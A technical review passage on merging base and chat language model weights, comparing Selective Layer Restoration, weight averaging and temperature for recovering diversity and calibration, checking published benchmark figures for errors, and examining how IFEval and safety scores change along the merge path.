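A weight sweep uses the same λ in every layer, although the layers may not have contributed equally to the loss of diversity. Selective Layer Restoration (SLR), a method published in February 2026, returns one continuous block of layers to the base model's weights and leaves the others alone:

$$\theta_\ell = \begin{cases} \theta_{\text{base},\ell} & \text{if } i \le \ell \le j \\ \theta_{\text{chat},\ell} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

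In other words, λ is 0 inside the block and 1 outside it. A model with 32 layers has 528 possible blocks, so testing each one on stories and poems would take a lot of computation. SLR therefore chooses the block with a test called Constrained Random Character, which takes very little computation because each answer is a single token. The test asks the model for one random character from an allowed set, such as the lowercase letters, and scores validity (whether the answer belongs to the set) and the entropy of the answers. For lowercase letters, an ideal model would always give a letter and would choose each of the 26 equally often, for an entropy of 4.7 bits.

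The developers compared SLR with Proxy-Soup, an ordinary average of the base and chat weights whose mixing weight they also chose with the random-character test. They applied both methods to Llama-3.1-8B and to Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. The models wrote jokes, poems and stories at a temperature of 1.0, and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the results. Poems and stories could earn up to 20 points on each of ten criteria, such as imagery and consistency of tone. The developers measured diversity with embeddings.

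In the reported averages over three models and three tasks, SLR raised diversity more than Proxy-Soup did (42.5% against 27.3%) and lowered quality less (2.1% against 6.0%). In one set of examples, the Llama chat model answers "Tell me a joke" three times with the same joke about Pavlov's dogs and Schrödinger's cat. The SLR version gives that joke once, then one about a fake noodle and one about atoms.

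Both methods at least doubled the diversity of Qwen's jokes, which has a large effect on these averages. The median gain over the nine combinations of model and task is 13% for Proxy-Soup and 34% for SLR.

### Questions with many correct answers

Diversity can also rise because a model makes more mistakes. The SLR tests therefore used questions that have a known list of correct answers, such as "Name a National Park of the United States", with 128 samples per question. Precision is the share of samples that were correct, and coverage is the share of the listed answers that appeared at least once. The table gives both as percentages.

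| Version | Llama coverage | Llama precision | Qwen coverage | Qwen precision | Gemma coverage | Gemma precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 20.4 | 98.6 | 8.6 | 99.9 | 9.6 | 99.4 |
| Proxy-Soup | 28.5 | 98.1 | 12.4 | 97.7 | 12.1 | 99.3 |
| SLR | 46.1 | 96.8 | 22.6 | 97.8 | 30.7 | 97.8 |
| Same number of layers restored at the start | 20.1 | 97.0 | 7.9 | 97.4 | 9.4 | 99.2 |
| Same number of layers restored at the end | 27.4 | 90.1 | 20.6 | 69.5 | 23.0 | 95.1 |
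| Chat model at temperature 1.5 | 32.9 | 98.2 | 12.3 | 98.5 | 16.7 | 99.0 |

SLR more than doubled coverage in every model and lowered precision by about two points. The entropy of the correct answers also rose, by 113% on average compared with 29% for Proxy-Soup, so the extra variety consists of correct answers. For example, eight samples from the Llama chat model all name Yellowstone, while eight from the SLR version name eight different parks.

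Restoring the first layers barely increased coverage, while restoring the last layers increased it but produced many more wrong answers, especially in Qwen. The change that narrowed these models' answers seems to be concentrated in the middle layers, or at least easiest to undo there.

The last row of the table weakens the case for weight averaging, because raising the chat model's temperature to 1.5 gave more coverage than Proxy-Soup for Llama and Gemma and the same coverage for Qwen, with similar precision. In creative writing, the chat model at temperature 1.5 produced more varied writing than Proxy-Soup at 1.0 in six of eight cases, and the judge rated its writing higher in all eight. These counts exclude Qwen's stories, whose diversity figures look wrong.

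Raising the temperature worked well here partly because of min-p sampling, which discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. Without a safeguard like this, high temperatures let in very unlikely words. Even so, raising the chat model's temperature to 1.5 left its coverage much lower than SLR's.

Changing the prompt also removed most of Proxy-Soup's advantage. When the developers asked for four answers at a time with a probability for each, coverage was 36.5% for Llama's chat model and 37.1% for its Proxy-Soup version. SLR reached 64.3%.

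To test reasoning, the developers used GSM8K problems that the chat model had failed when it always chose the most likely token. With 64 attempts per problem, Gemma's chat model solved 26% of them, Proxy-Soup 44% and SLR 84%. This selection favours any altered model, because a model that fails different problems will solve some of these even if it is no better overall. The gap between the two altered models is more informative than either model's gap over the chat model, although SLR may benefit from having moved further from the chat model.

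### Errors in the published figures

As printed, the mixing weights for Llama and Gemma make Proxy-Soup 85% to 90% base model (λ = 0.10 to 0.15). This is hard to reconcile with the scores. For Llama, Proxy-Soup raised diversity in creative writing by only 6% to 19% and lowered quality by 4% to 6%. Both should have changed much more in a model so close to its base. In Olmo 3, the base model was nearly three times as diverse as the final chat models. Hu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B passes only 14% of IFEval prompts at λ = 0.1, compared with 73% for the chat model and 8% for the base model.

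The small changes make more sense if the printed figure is the chat model's share, so that λ is 0.85 to 0.90. Proxy-Soup would then cover the first part of the path from the chat model back to the base model. Llama's diversity rose by an average of 11% there, with no sign of a jump like the one in its calibration. The results don't include the base model's diversity on these tasks, so we can't calculate what share of the lost diversity was recovered.

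On this reading, Proxy-Soup is a small step towards the base model, and a larger step would presumably give more diversity. But SLR also lost less quality on average, so the small step cannot explain all of Proxy-Soup's disadvantage against SLR. A fair test would compare SLR with weight averages at every λ.

In the table of creative-writing scores, Qwen's stories have exactly the same diversity figures at a temperature of 1.0 as its poems: 0.152 for the chat model, 0.179 for Proxy-Soup and 0.190 for SLR. At 1.5, the story figures are 0.324, 0.336 and 0.385. The same increase in temperature raised story diversity by only 8% to 15% in the other two chat models, so the correct figure for Qwen's chat model at 1.0 is probably about 0.3. SLR's average gain of 42.5% includes the repeated figures.

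Recalculating the Proxy-Soup averages from the table gives a 24% gain in diversity and a 7% loss of quality, not 27.3% and 6.0%. Another copying error may be one cause, since the table lists the same mean and spread for Gemma's jokes under Proxy-Soup as for Qwen's jokes under SLR.

The main comparison holds despite these errors, because the results at a temperature of 1.5 don't repeat the story figures. At that temperature, Proxy-Soup raised diversity by 23% on average and lowered quality by 7.5%, while SLR raised diversity by 42% and left quality almost unchanged.

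### Splitting the model at every layer

Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, took the first i layers from the chat model and the rest from the base model. They tested every possible split, which gave 31 merged models for LLaMA 2 7B and 27 for Qwen2.5-7B. Each step in the series changes the source of one layer, so the series is another path between the two models, though not a straight line.

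Each model generated ten outputs for each of 500 inputs in translation, summarisation, story writing and dialogue. Embedding-based diversity generally moved from the base model's level towards the chat model's as i increased, and nearly every merge was more diverse than the chat model. This suggests that the change is gradual and that no single layer is responsible. The exception was Qwen in story writing, where merges at intermediate splits produced more diverse stories than the base model.

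On word-level diversity, by contrast, some merges scored higher than both original models in many tasks. For LLaMA 2, this happened at 25 of the 31 splits on stories but only two on dialogue. The excess over both models could come from useful variety or from the two halves of the network fitting together badly, but it isn't a recovery of anything the base model had. Sumita and colleagues did not score the quality of stories or dialogue, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

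They did score translations and summaries, using automatic measures of similarity to human-written references. For LLaMA 2, quality generally rose as more layers came from the chat model, so there was a trade-off between quality and diversity. For Qwen, the chat model scored below its base model and every merge on both tasks. This is probably because all the models received plain text in a base model's format, without a chat template, which put the chat model at a disadvantage. The Qwen curves are therefore weak evidence of how much quality one must give up for diversity in normal use.

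Sumita and colleagues also compared the merges with varying the temperature from 0 to 2. For each method, they measured the area of the diversity–quality graph made up of points that at least one version beat on both measures. The merges covered a larger area in most settings. This is a better result against temperature than Proxy-Soup's, but the merges had the advantage of a choice among all the splits, and the temperature runs didn't use min-p sampling, going by the description of the main comparison.

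Their working hypothesis was that variety in wording depends more on the lower layers and variety in content more on the higher ones. Reversing the order of the two models gave results largely consistent with this. The SLR experiments fit the hypothesis less well, because restoring the last layers increased the variety of answers but restoring a middle block did so more effectively.

### Predicting how groups of people answer

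These diversity scores don't measure whether a model's answers vary in the same way as people's. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of human responses to test this. The questions include political opinions, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. The prompt describes a group, such as US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the model predicts how that group's answers split across the options.

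SimBench measures the error by total variation distance and compares it with the error of a uniform guess U, which gives every option the same probability:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TV}(P,Q)}{\text{TV}(P,U)}\right)$$

A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. In the earlier example, where people split 50/30/20 and the model 80/15/5, the model's distance is 0.30 and a uniform guess's distance is 0.17, so the model scores −80. An overconfident model can therefore score worse than a uniform guess even when it ranks the options correctly. The denominator is the uniform guess's average distance over the whole dataset, because using a single question's distance would mean dividing by zero whenever people split evenly.

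The effect of post-training on this score depends on the model. Some of the published pairs are below.

| Pair | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.7 | 18.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.5 | 18.3 |

The smaller Qwen and Llama models became worse at predicting people, and the larger models became better. In a weight sweep, moving Qwen2.5-3B back to its base model could therefore recover a large loss, while moving Gemma-3-12B all the way back would lose more than half of its score.

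A base model's prediction is the probability it gives each option as its next token. Chat models had to write out percentages instead, because their token probabilities scored much worse, often far below zero. So a chat model's score measures how well it can estimate the distribution of people's answers. This is a weaker sense of "match to human answers" than having the right distribution itself, since the chat model's own answers may be much less varied.

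### Agreement and disagreement

The effect of post-training varied consistently with how much people agreed, which the average scores don't show. Hu, Baumann and colleagues compared 13 base models with their chat versions on questions sorted by the entropy of the human answers, divided by its maximum so that 0 means complete agreement and 1 an even split. Where people mostly agreed, post-training improved the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8 (a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a question with two options), above which the base models did better.

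The correlation between human entropy and the benefit of post-training was −0.94 for averages over groups of questions. Individual questions are much less predictable. A regression on single predictions that also accounted for the model and the dataset explained only 17% of the variation in error.

The paper attributes the pattern to how the two stages treat mistakes. Pretraining penalises a model heavily for giving almost no probability to something people do write, so the model learns to cover all the common possibilities. In RLHF, a model can score well by concentrating on one kind of highly rated answer and ignoring equally valid ones, which helps when people agree but hurts when they don't.

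Base models may do well on divided questions only because they spread probability widely on every question. A uniform guess is also very accurate when people are evenly split and very inaccurate when they agree, and most base models score only slightly above a uniform guess overall. One could test this explanation by checking whether a base model spreads its probability more on questions where people disagree more.

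Hu, Baumann and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide the effect of post-training into two parts. Post-training lowered the entropy of the predictions by 0.11, which was associated with a loss of 1.7 points on SimBench. The other effects of post-training, probably including better understanding of instructions, were associated with a gain of 6.5 points, for a net gain of 4.7. But they computed entropy from token probabilities for base models and from written percentages for chat models, so this difference in method may account for part of the measured effect.

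These scores can be unstable across post-training checkpoints. The 13B version of OLMo-2, an earlier family from the developer of Olmo 3, scored 13.8 as a base model, −20.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 9.4 after DPO. A temporary difficulty in writing out sensible percentages could explain this fall and recovery. It seems unlikely that the model lost its knowledge of human opinion and then regained most of it.

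### A merge that beats both endpoints

Averaging the two models' weights should help if it restores some of the base model's spread while keeping the chat model's ability to do the task. Hu and colleagues report a merge that scores 20.4 on SimBench, compared with 7.7 for its base model and 18.2 for its chat model. They don't name the model or give the value of λ. The model is probably Gemma-3-12B, because the SimBench paper reports similar scores for it, 7.7 for the base version and 18.6 for the chat version.

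In this case, a merge between the two endpoints matches human answers best. The recovered share is not useful because the base model matches human answers less well than the chat model does, so the formula gives −0.21 for a merge that is better than either model.

The gain over the chat model is 2.2 points, or less than 0.01 in total variation distance. Standard errors for the best models on SimBench are about half a point, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the gain, though picking the best of several merges would exaggerate it somewhat. The size is plausible given the statistical model above, in which lost entropy lowered scores by an average of 1.7 points.

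One merge doesn't show that greater entropy caused the improvement. Hu and colleagues present the improvement as a benefit of restored calibration, but they don't separate questions people agree on from questions that divide them. If their explanation is right, most of the gain over the chat model should come from the divided questions. They also don't say whether the merge gave its prediction through token probabilities or written percentages. If a sweep switched between these methods partway along the path, the curve could jump because of the switch rather than the weights.

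Other kinds of training can also improve the match. Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored 8.5 on SimBench, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for the ordinary chat version. But Centaur kept more of the base model's advantage on divided questions than the chat version did. Hu, Baumann and colleagues suggest that the best simulators will have to combine both strengths, and they mention weight averaging as a possible way to do this.

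### Perplexity and MAUVE along the path

Kang and colleagues found that the base and chat models differ greatly in MAUVE and in perplexity on human text. Neither Hu and colleagues' sweep nor the SLR experiments include these measures, so they don't show how either one changes between the two models. The closest evidence is the map of 36 Llama-2 mixtures described earlier, in which the log-likelihoods of ordinary text formed a continuous grid.

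Theory does make a prediction about perplexity. If the averaged model's probabilities are the geometric mixture of the endpoints' probabilities, then

$$\ln \text{PPL}(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\ln \text{PPL}_{\text{base}} + \lambda \ln \text{PPL}_{\text{chat}} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln Z_t$$

where Z_t is the sum of p_base^(1−λ) · p_chat^λ over all possible tokens at position t. This sum is never greater than 1, so its logarithm is never positive. The averaged model's log-perplexity must therefore lie on or below the straight line between the endpoints. If perplexity were 13 for the base model and 23 for the chat model, for example, it could be no higher than 17.3 at λ = 0.5. A measured value above that limit would show that the network is not close to linear along the path, provided that every model received the same prompt.

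The earlier example with four possible tokens shows how early recovery could come. If people choose the tokens with exactly the base model's probabilities, the recovered shares are as follows.

| λ | Confidence | Entropy | Log-perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Log-perplexity recovers fastest because it heavily weights tokens to which the chat model gives almost no probability. If the base model gives such a token a probability of 10%, raising the token's probability from one in a million to three in ten thousand removes about half of its extra penalty. But the token would almost certainly not appear in ten samples. A sweep could therefore find that perplexity on human text had mostly recovered while repeated answers were nearly as uniform as before.

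## Does instruction following fall faster than the other properties recover?

Moving from a chat model towards its base model restores calibration and some diversity, but eventually destroys instruction following. An averaged model is useful only if calibration and diversity recover faster than instruction following declines. Hu and colleagues measured both calibration and instruction following (on IFEval) for the same merged models, so those two can be compared directly. They report diversity only as a graph, which doesn't allow a direct comparison.

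### Calibration and IFEval side by side

The table gives the share of calibration recovered (from the ECE on MMLU-Pro) and the share of the IFEval advantage retained, both calculated from the SLERP merges' scores.

| Pair | λ = 0.9: calibration recovered | λ = 0.9: IFEval retained | λ = 0.8: calibration recovered | λ = 0.8: IFEval retained | λ = 0.5: calibration recovered | λ = 0.5: IFEval retained |
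|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.08 | 0.24 |

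Instruction following falls faster than calibration recovers when the two shares add up to less than 1. That happens at all three values of λ for Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the other five pairs, the sum is above 1 at all three values, though only just for Gemma-3-12B at λ = 0.5.

The most useful merges come from the two larger Gemma models and lie close to the chat model. At λ = 0.8, Gemma-3-27B passes 75.6% of IFEval prompts, compared with 80.6% for the chat model. Its ECE falls from 0.478 to 0.312, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro rises by 2.8 points. Between λ = 0.8 and 0.6, however, the IFEval score drops by another 23 points while the ECE falls by only 0.058. Gemma-3-12B shows a similar pattern, with an IFEval score that barely changes between λ = 1 and 0.9 and then falls steeply between 0.9 and 0.6.

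Qwen2.5-7B loses 15 points on IFEval in the first tenth of the path, but only 5 more between λ = 0.9 and 0.5, while its ECE nearly halves. Anyone willing to accept the initial loss might as well go to the midpoint. Qwen2.5-3B is similar, but the 1.5B model loses four fifths of its IFEval advantage over the base model in the first tenth, which leaves little instruction following to give up for better calibration.

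Llama-3.1-8B has the highest sum in the table, 1.44 at λ = 0.9, but the sum shouldn't be taken as a measure of usefulness. This merge recovers nearly all of the base model's calibration, yet it passes 39% of prompts, compared with 73% for the chat model, and few people would accept that exchange in a chat model.

As defined earlier, a change is sudden if a single interval accounts for most of the gap. The fall on IFEval is sudden for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one interval accounts for 79% of the gap, and barely sudden for Llama (52%). In the other five pairs, the largest interval accounts for 19% to 35%.

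Compounding token errors can't be the main reason for the shape of the curves in both families. If they were, long answers should deteriorate first, and solutions to MATH problems usually take many steps. But at λ = 0.8, Gemma-3-12B keeps 93% of its advantage on MATH and 83% on IFEval. Qwen2.5-7B does fit the prediction, keeping 49% on MATH and 68% on IFEval.

### Few-shot scores against AlpacaEval

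İrsoy and colleagues asked a related question about 18 models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma-2 and OLMo families. They hoped to recover few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, at the risk of lowering the models' win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. They did not measure calibration.

İrsoy and colleagues average their few-shot score over 21 datasets, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension, arithmetic on financial tables and headline classification. In some tasks the model ranks listed options by probability, and in others it writes an answer. When they tested a dataset in several ways, they counted only the best result.

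All 18 models had their best few-shot score at some λ below 1. A merge beat both endpoints for every model except Mixtral 8×22B, whose base model did best. The median gain over the better endpoint was 1.3 points and the largest was 2.5. The table shows some of these models, with the change in win rate at each model's best λ for few-shot learning.

| Model | Few-shot, base | Few-shot, chat | Few-shot, best merge | λ of best merge | Change in win rate, points |
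|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.64 |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.81 |
| Llama-3 70B | 68.5 | 66.6 | 70.4 | 0.375 | −6.02 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 0.625 | −5.58 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 43.2 | 45.4 | 45.9 | 0.625 | −8.93 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.93 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 57.6 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 0.5 | −6.52 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 0.75 | −1.57 |

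The few-shot prompts were plain text, typically a question followed by the word "Answer", which is a base model's usual format. This probably lowered the chat endpoint's scores, and some of the gain from a lower λ may come from handling that format better rather than from recovered knowledge. Taking the best score from several ways of testing each dataset reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because they all used plain text.

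The best merge for few-shot learning always had a lower win rate than the chat model, by a median of 6.5 points. But in many of the models, especially the larger ones, the win rate stayed near the chat model's until λ was well below 1. With a relative loss of at most 1% in win rate, Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B can both go down to λ = 0.625, which improves their few-shot scores by 5.9% and 4.9%. Llama-3.3 70B can go down to 0.75, for a gain of 1.7%. In a few models, the win rate was slightly higher than the chat model's at some λ between 0.6 and 1.

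In the large models, the win rate stays level at first and falls later. Llama-2 70B has lost almost nothing at 0.625 but more than 16 points at 0.25. Size seems to have the same effect on IFEval in the Gemma family. At λ = 0.8, the 4B model retains 58%, while the two larger models retain 83% and 92%. İrsoy and colleagues suggest that developers could average in a little of the base model as the last step of post-training.

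### The conflict over Llama-3.1-8B

The two sweeps give different results for Llama-3.1-8B. İrsoy and colleagues found a loss of 5.58 points in win rate at λ = 0.625. Hu and colleagues' merge at λ = 0.6 passes 26% of IFEval prompts and keeps 27% of the chat model's advantage, while their merge at λ = 0.7 passes 29% and keeps 32%.

A 5.58-point drop in win rate may be a larger loss than it sounds. It would leave the chat model with 78% of its original win rate if it had won 25% of its comparisons, or 86% if it had won 40%, both still far above a third.

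A merge could lose the precision that IFEval tests but keep the helpful manner that AlpacaEval rewards. This doesn't explain why precision falls so severely in Llama and hardly at all in Gemma-3-12B at λ = 0.9.

Strict prompt-level scoring doesn't fully explain the decline either. It exaggerates losses, but if every prompt contained two independent instructions, pass rates of 73% at λ = 1 and 26% at λ = 0.6 would still correspond to a severe decline per instruction, from 85% to 51%. The same scoring rule also applied to Gemma.

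A study using a medical model makes the difference in tests look even less important. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) merged Llama-3.1-8B's chat model with GatorTronLlama, a version of its base model with further pretraining on medical text. Like Hu and colleagues, they used mergekit and the LM Evaluation Harness and varied λ in steps of 0.1. On IFEval, GatorTronLlama scored 22.4, the chat model 52.5, and the SLERP merge at λ = 0.7 scored 51.7. The merge kept 97% of the chat model's advantage, while Hu and colleagues' merge at the same λ kept 32%.

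GatorTronLlama's merges with the chat model remained usable, and some were better at medical questions than either parent, with a peak at λ = 0.4. Results in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) suggest that the clinical path should, if anything, be the rougher one. Wang found that further pretraining moved Qwen2.5 models much further from their base weights than ordinary post-training did. Along straight lines between the 1.5B base model and its coding and maths versions, the loss on Wikipedia text rose by about 7 nats per token, enough to make the merges useless.

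The two studies also report different scores for the same model. Llama-3.1-8B's chat release passes 73.0% of IFEval prompts in Hu and colleagues' results but scores 52.5 in Lyu and colleagues'. The second figure averages the prompt-level score with the score for individual instructions, which is normally higher, so the prompt-level gap is probably more than 20 points. The most likely cause is the chat template. If Lyu and colleagues tested every model on plain text, their chat model would score lower because the format was unfamiliar, but their curve would have no break caused by a change of format.

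İrsoy and colleagues probably avoided such a break in the opposite way, by using a template for every merge. They skipped AlpacaEval for base models without a template, which suggests this. But in Hu and colleagues' sweep, the chat release may have received the template while the merges did not. The curve would then fall steeply between λ = 1 and 0.9 even if the change in weights did no harm.

A missing template would explain only part of the conflict. At λ = 0.7, Lyu and colleagues' merge scores 51.7 and Hu and colleagues' scores 28.8, and the different scoring rules are unlikely to account for a gap that large. If neither merge had a template, something else must have lowered Hu and colleagues' scores, possibly the stop token. In the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, a chat model ends its turn with a special token that differs from the base model's token for the end of a document. If the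 testing program stops only at the base model's token, the model can keep writing after it has finished its answer, and the extra text can break a word limit or follow a phrase that was supposed to end the response.

### Signs of inconsistent testing

The strongest evidence of a problem comes from Hu and colleagues' merges of Qwen2.5-7B. Their plain averages and SLERP merges have different IFEval scores, as mentioned earlier, but nearly equal calibration at every λ (at λ = 0.6, for example, the ECE is 0.169 for the plain average and 0.171 for SLERP).

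| λ | IFEval, SLERP | IFEval, plain average | MATH, SLERP | MATH, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 56.8 | 56.9 | 35.8 | 34.6 |
| 0.8 | 58.0 | 36.4 | 35.5 | 33.5 |
| 0.7 | 55.8 | 34.0 | 32.3 | 32.0 |
| 0.6 | 53.4 | 32.7 | 30.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.5 | 51.4 | 50.1 | 28.7 | 29.0 |
| 0.4 | 44.9 | 27.0 | 26.3 | 28.4 |
| 0.3 | 40.7 | 43.3 | 26.3 | 25.9 |
| 0.2 | 35.5 | 23.1 | 25.3 | 25.6 |

At λ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the plain average and SLERP agree to within about 3 points. At the other five values in the table, the plain average scores 12 to 22 points lower. These five scores rise steadily with λ, and each is between 60% and 65% of the corresponding SLERP score. That is roughly what one would see if those five merges had been tested under a different setting.

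The five low-scoring merges do about as well on MATH as their SLERP counterparts. Damaged weights should lower MATH scores too, so the weights are probably fine and the problem probably lies in how the IFEval runs handled the prompt or the end of the answer. A failure to stop could explain the pattern, since a maths answer can still be right if the model keeps generating text after it. Qwen2.5-3B has the same problem at λ = 0.6 and 0.7, where the plain averages score 29 and 30 and the SLERP merges score 43 and 48.

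A different irregularity in the Llama results is that eight of the nine DARE-TIES scores cannot be strict prompt-level scores. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a strict prompt-level score must be a whole number divided by 541, as all of Llama's SLERP scores are. The printed DARE-TIES score at λ = 0.1 is 28.81%, but 155 prompts would give 28.65% and 156 would give 28.84%. These eight merges must have been scored some other way, perhaps with an average like Lyu and colleagues'.

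That would explain the odd shape of the DARE-TIES curve, which jumps from 7.8 at the base model to 28.8 at λ = 0.1, rises slowly to 35.6 at λ = 0.9, and then jumps to 73.0 at the chat model. The same merges look normal on MMLU-Pro, where accuracy at λ = 0.1 is 33.6% and ECE is 0.055, the same as for SLERP. So the DARE-TIES curve doesn't confirm that Llama's instruction following collapses near the chat model.

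Some instability on IFEval may be hard to avoid. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) merged Qwen3-8B with base models adapted to Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish. Instruction-following scores varied more between merging methods than scores for translation or other benchmarks, and no method was clearly best. But those methods can produce quite different weights, so the study doesn't explain a 20-point gap between two merges of Qwen2.5-7B as close as a plain average and a SLERP merge.

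### Gemma-3-12B on both sides of the chat model

Hu and colleagues also built models with λ above 1, which exaggerate the changes made by post-training, and concluded that this only does harm. Gemma-3-12B's IFEval score falls to 58.8 at λ = 1.5 and 10.4 at λ = 2, and its MATH score falls to almost zero. The models just above λ = 1 are more informative because they show whether the step between 0.9 and 1 is part of a longer trend. The confidence figures below are estimated as accuracy plus ECE.

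| λ | Confidence on MMLU-Pro, % | Confidence on GPQA, % | IFEval, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 78 | 72 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 76 | 67 |
| 0.9 | 84 | 80 | 76 |
| 1 | 93 | 93 | 77 |
| 1.1 | 93 | 95 | 75 |
| 1.2 | 93 | 96 | 71 |

Confidence on MMLU-Pro rises by about 3 points per tenth of the path, jumps by 9 just before the chat model, and then stops rising. On GPQA the jump is 13 points, with much smaller steps on both sides. The 100% limit on confidence doesn't fully explain this shape, because a curve approaching a limit should rise more slowly before it goes flat.

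Moving from 1 to 1.1 on the path changes almost nothing, which the sharp-minimum account doesn't predict. If the chat model sat at the bottom of a narrow minimum, moving a tenth of the path in either direction should disturb it.

Using one prompt for the models up to λ = 0.9 and another for those from λ = 1 upwards would produce a step like this. The exaggerated models would then share a prompt with the chat release but not with the ordinary merges, which is conceivable because Hu and colleagues ran the exaggerated models as a separate experiment. However, the step may be too large for this explanation. In the study of six pairs described earlier, applying the chat template raised the ECE by only 2.7 points on average, whereas the unexplained part of the step is about 7 points on MMLU-Pro.

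Gemma's IFEval score never changes abruptly, which could mean either that the template stayed the same or that this model follows instructions equally well without one. Stop tokens can't have caused the jump in confidence, because the model generates no text when it answers MMLU-Pro and GPQA questions.

### The drop on ToxiGen

Gemma-3-12B's sudden drop on ToxiGen, where higher scores are supposed to be safer, also appears in Qwen2.5-7B.

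| λ | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (chat) | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.0 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 0.6 | 45.9 | 58.2 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 58.0 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 59.3 |
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 60.3 |

For Qwen, moving a tenth of the way from the chat model to the base model even takes the score past the base model's. If this result is taken at face value, a slight move away from the chat model removes most of its safety training.

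The scores probably don't measure this. ToxiGen is a large set of toxic and harmless statements about 13 groups of people. As *Eureka* (2024) explains, researchers use it to test either whether a model can classify a statement as toxic or whether it writes something toxic when it continues a statement. Hu and colleagues describe theirs as a test of "generative toxicity", but they ran all their evaluations with the LM Evaluation Harness, whose documentation for *ToxiGen* describes the task as classifying text as hateful or not hateful. If they used that task, a low score means that the model is bad at recognising hate speech, not that it produces it.

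The scores look like those of a classifier that gives nearly every example the same label. Gemma scores 43.2% or 43.3% from the base model to λ = 0.5. If always choosing one label scores 43.2%, always choosing the other must score 56.8%, which is close to the scores of all the Qwen merges and of Gemma's merges at λ = 0.8 and 0.9. This would mean that Gemma's merges switch from giving nearly everything one label to giving nearly everything the other around λ = 0.7, and that only the chat model can do the task. This is an inference from the total scores, and counting each model's labels would confirm or refute it.

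Even so, the geometric mixture would not predict such a large drop in the first tenth of the path. With two options, the averaged model's log-odds would be 0.9 times the chat model's plus 0.1 times the base model's. The answer would flip only if the base model favoured the opposite label with log-odds more than nine times as large as the chat model's. If the chat model gave its label 60%, the base model would need to give the other label over 97%. Base models are rarely that certain about a question like this, and if Gemma's chat model is as confident on ToxiGen as on MMLU-Pro, almost no answers should flip. Either the network is far from linear in this interval or the prompt changed.

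Hu and colleagues used a second safety test, WMDP, which asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, so a lower score is safer. Gemma's scores stay between 56.2 and 58.8 along the whole path, and Qwen's between 58.4 and 62.5. The results don't quite support their argument that a merge is at least as safe as its base model, or the claim, added in the published version, that no merged model is less safe. Every Qwen merge in the sweep does worse than the base model on ToxiGen, by up to 2.5 points, and most merges of both models score slightly higher than their base model on WMDP. The differences are small, but there's no general reason for safety to stay between the endpoints when accuracy does not.

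### Evidence from other sweeps

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested refusals along the straight path from LLaMA-2-7B's weights to those of its chat model, in 20 steps. They gave each model 80 harmful requests and searched the answers for typical refusal phrases. They warn that the chat format must stay the same along the path, and they ran the sweep twice, once with Llama's template and once with plain text.

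With the template, models near the chat endpoint were as safe as the chat model. This surprised Peng and colleagues, because a small amount of fine-tuning can undo safety training, which had suggested that small changes to the chat model's weights might sharply reduce its safety. Their result comes from an older model and a fairly crude test, but it suggests that a sudden loss of safety near λ = 1 is not a general feature of the path when the format stays fixed.

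The study also shows how a template can distort a safety score. The base model tended to repeat the system prompt (the general instructions included in Llama's template), and the phrase search counted some of this repeated text as refusal. The base model therefore appeared safer with the template than without it.

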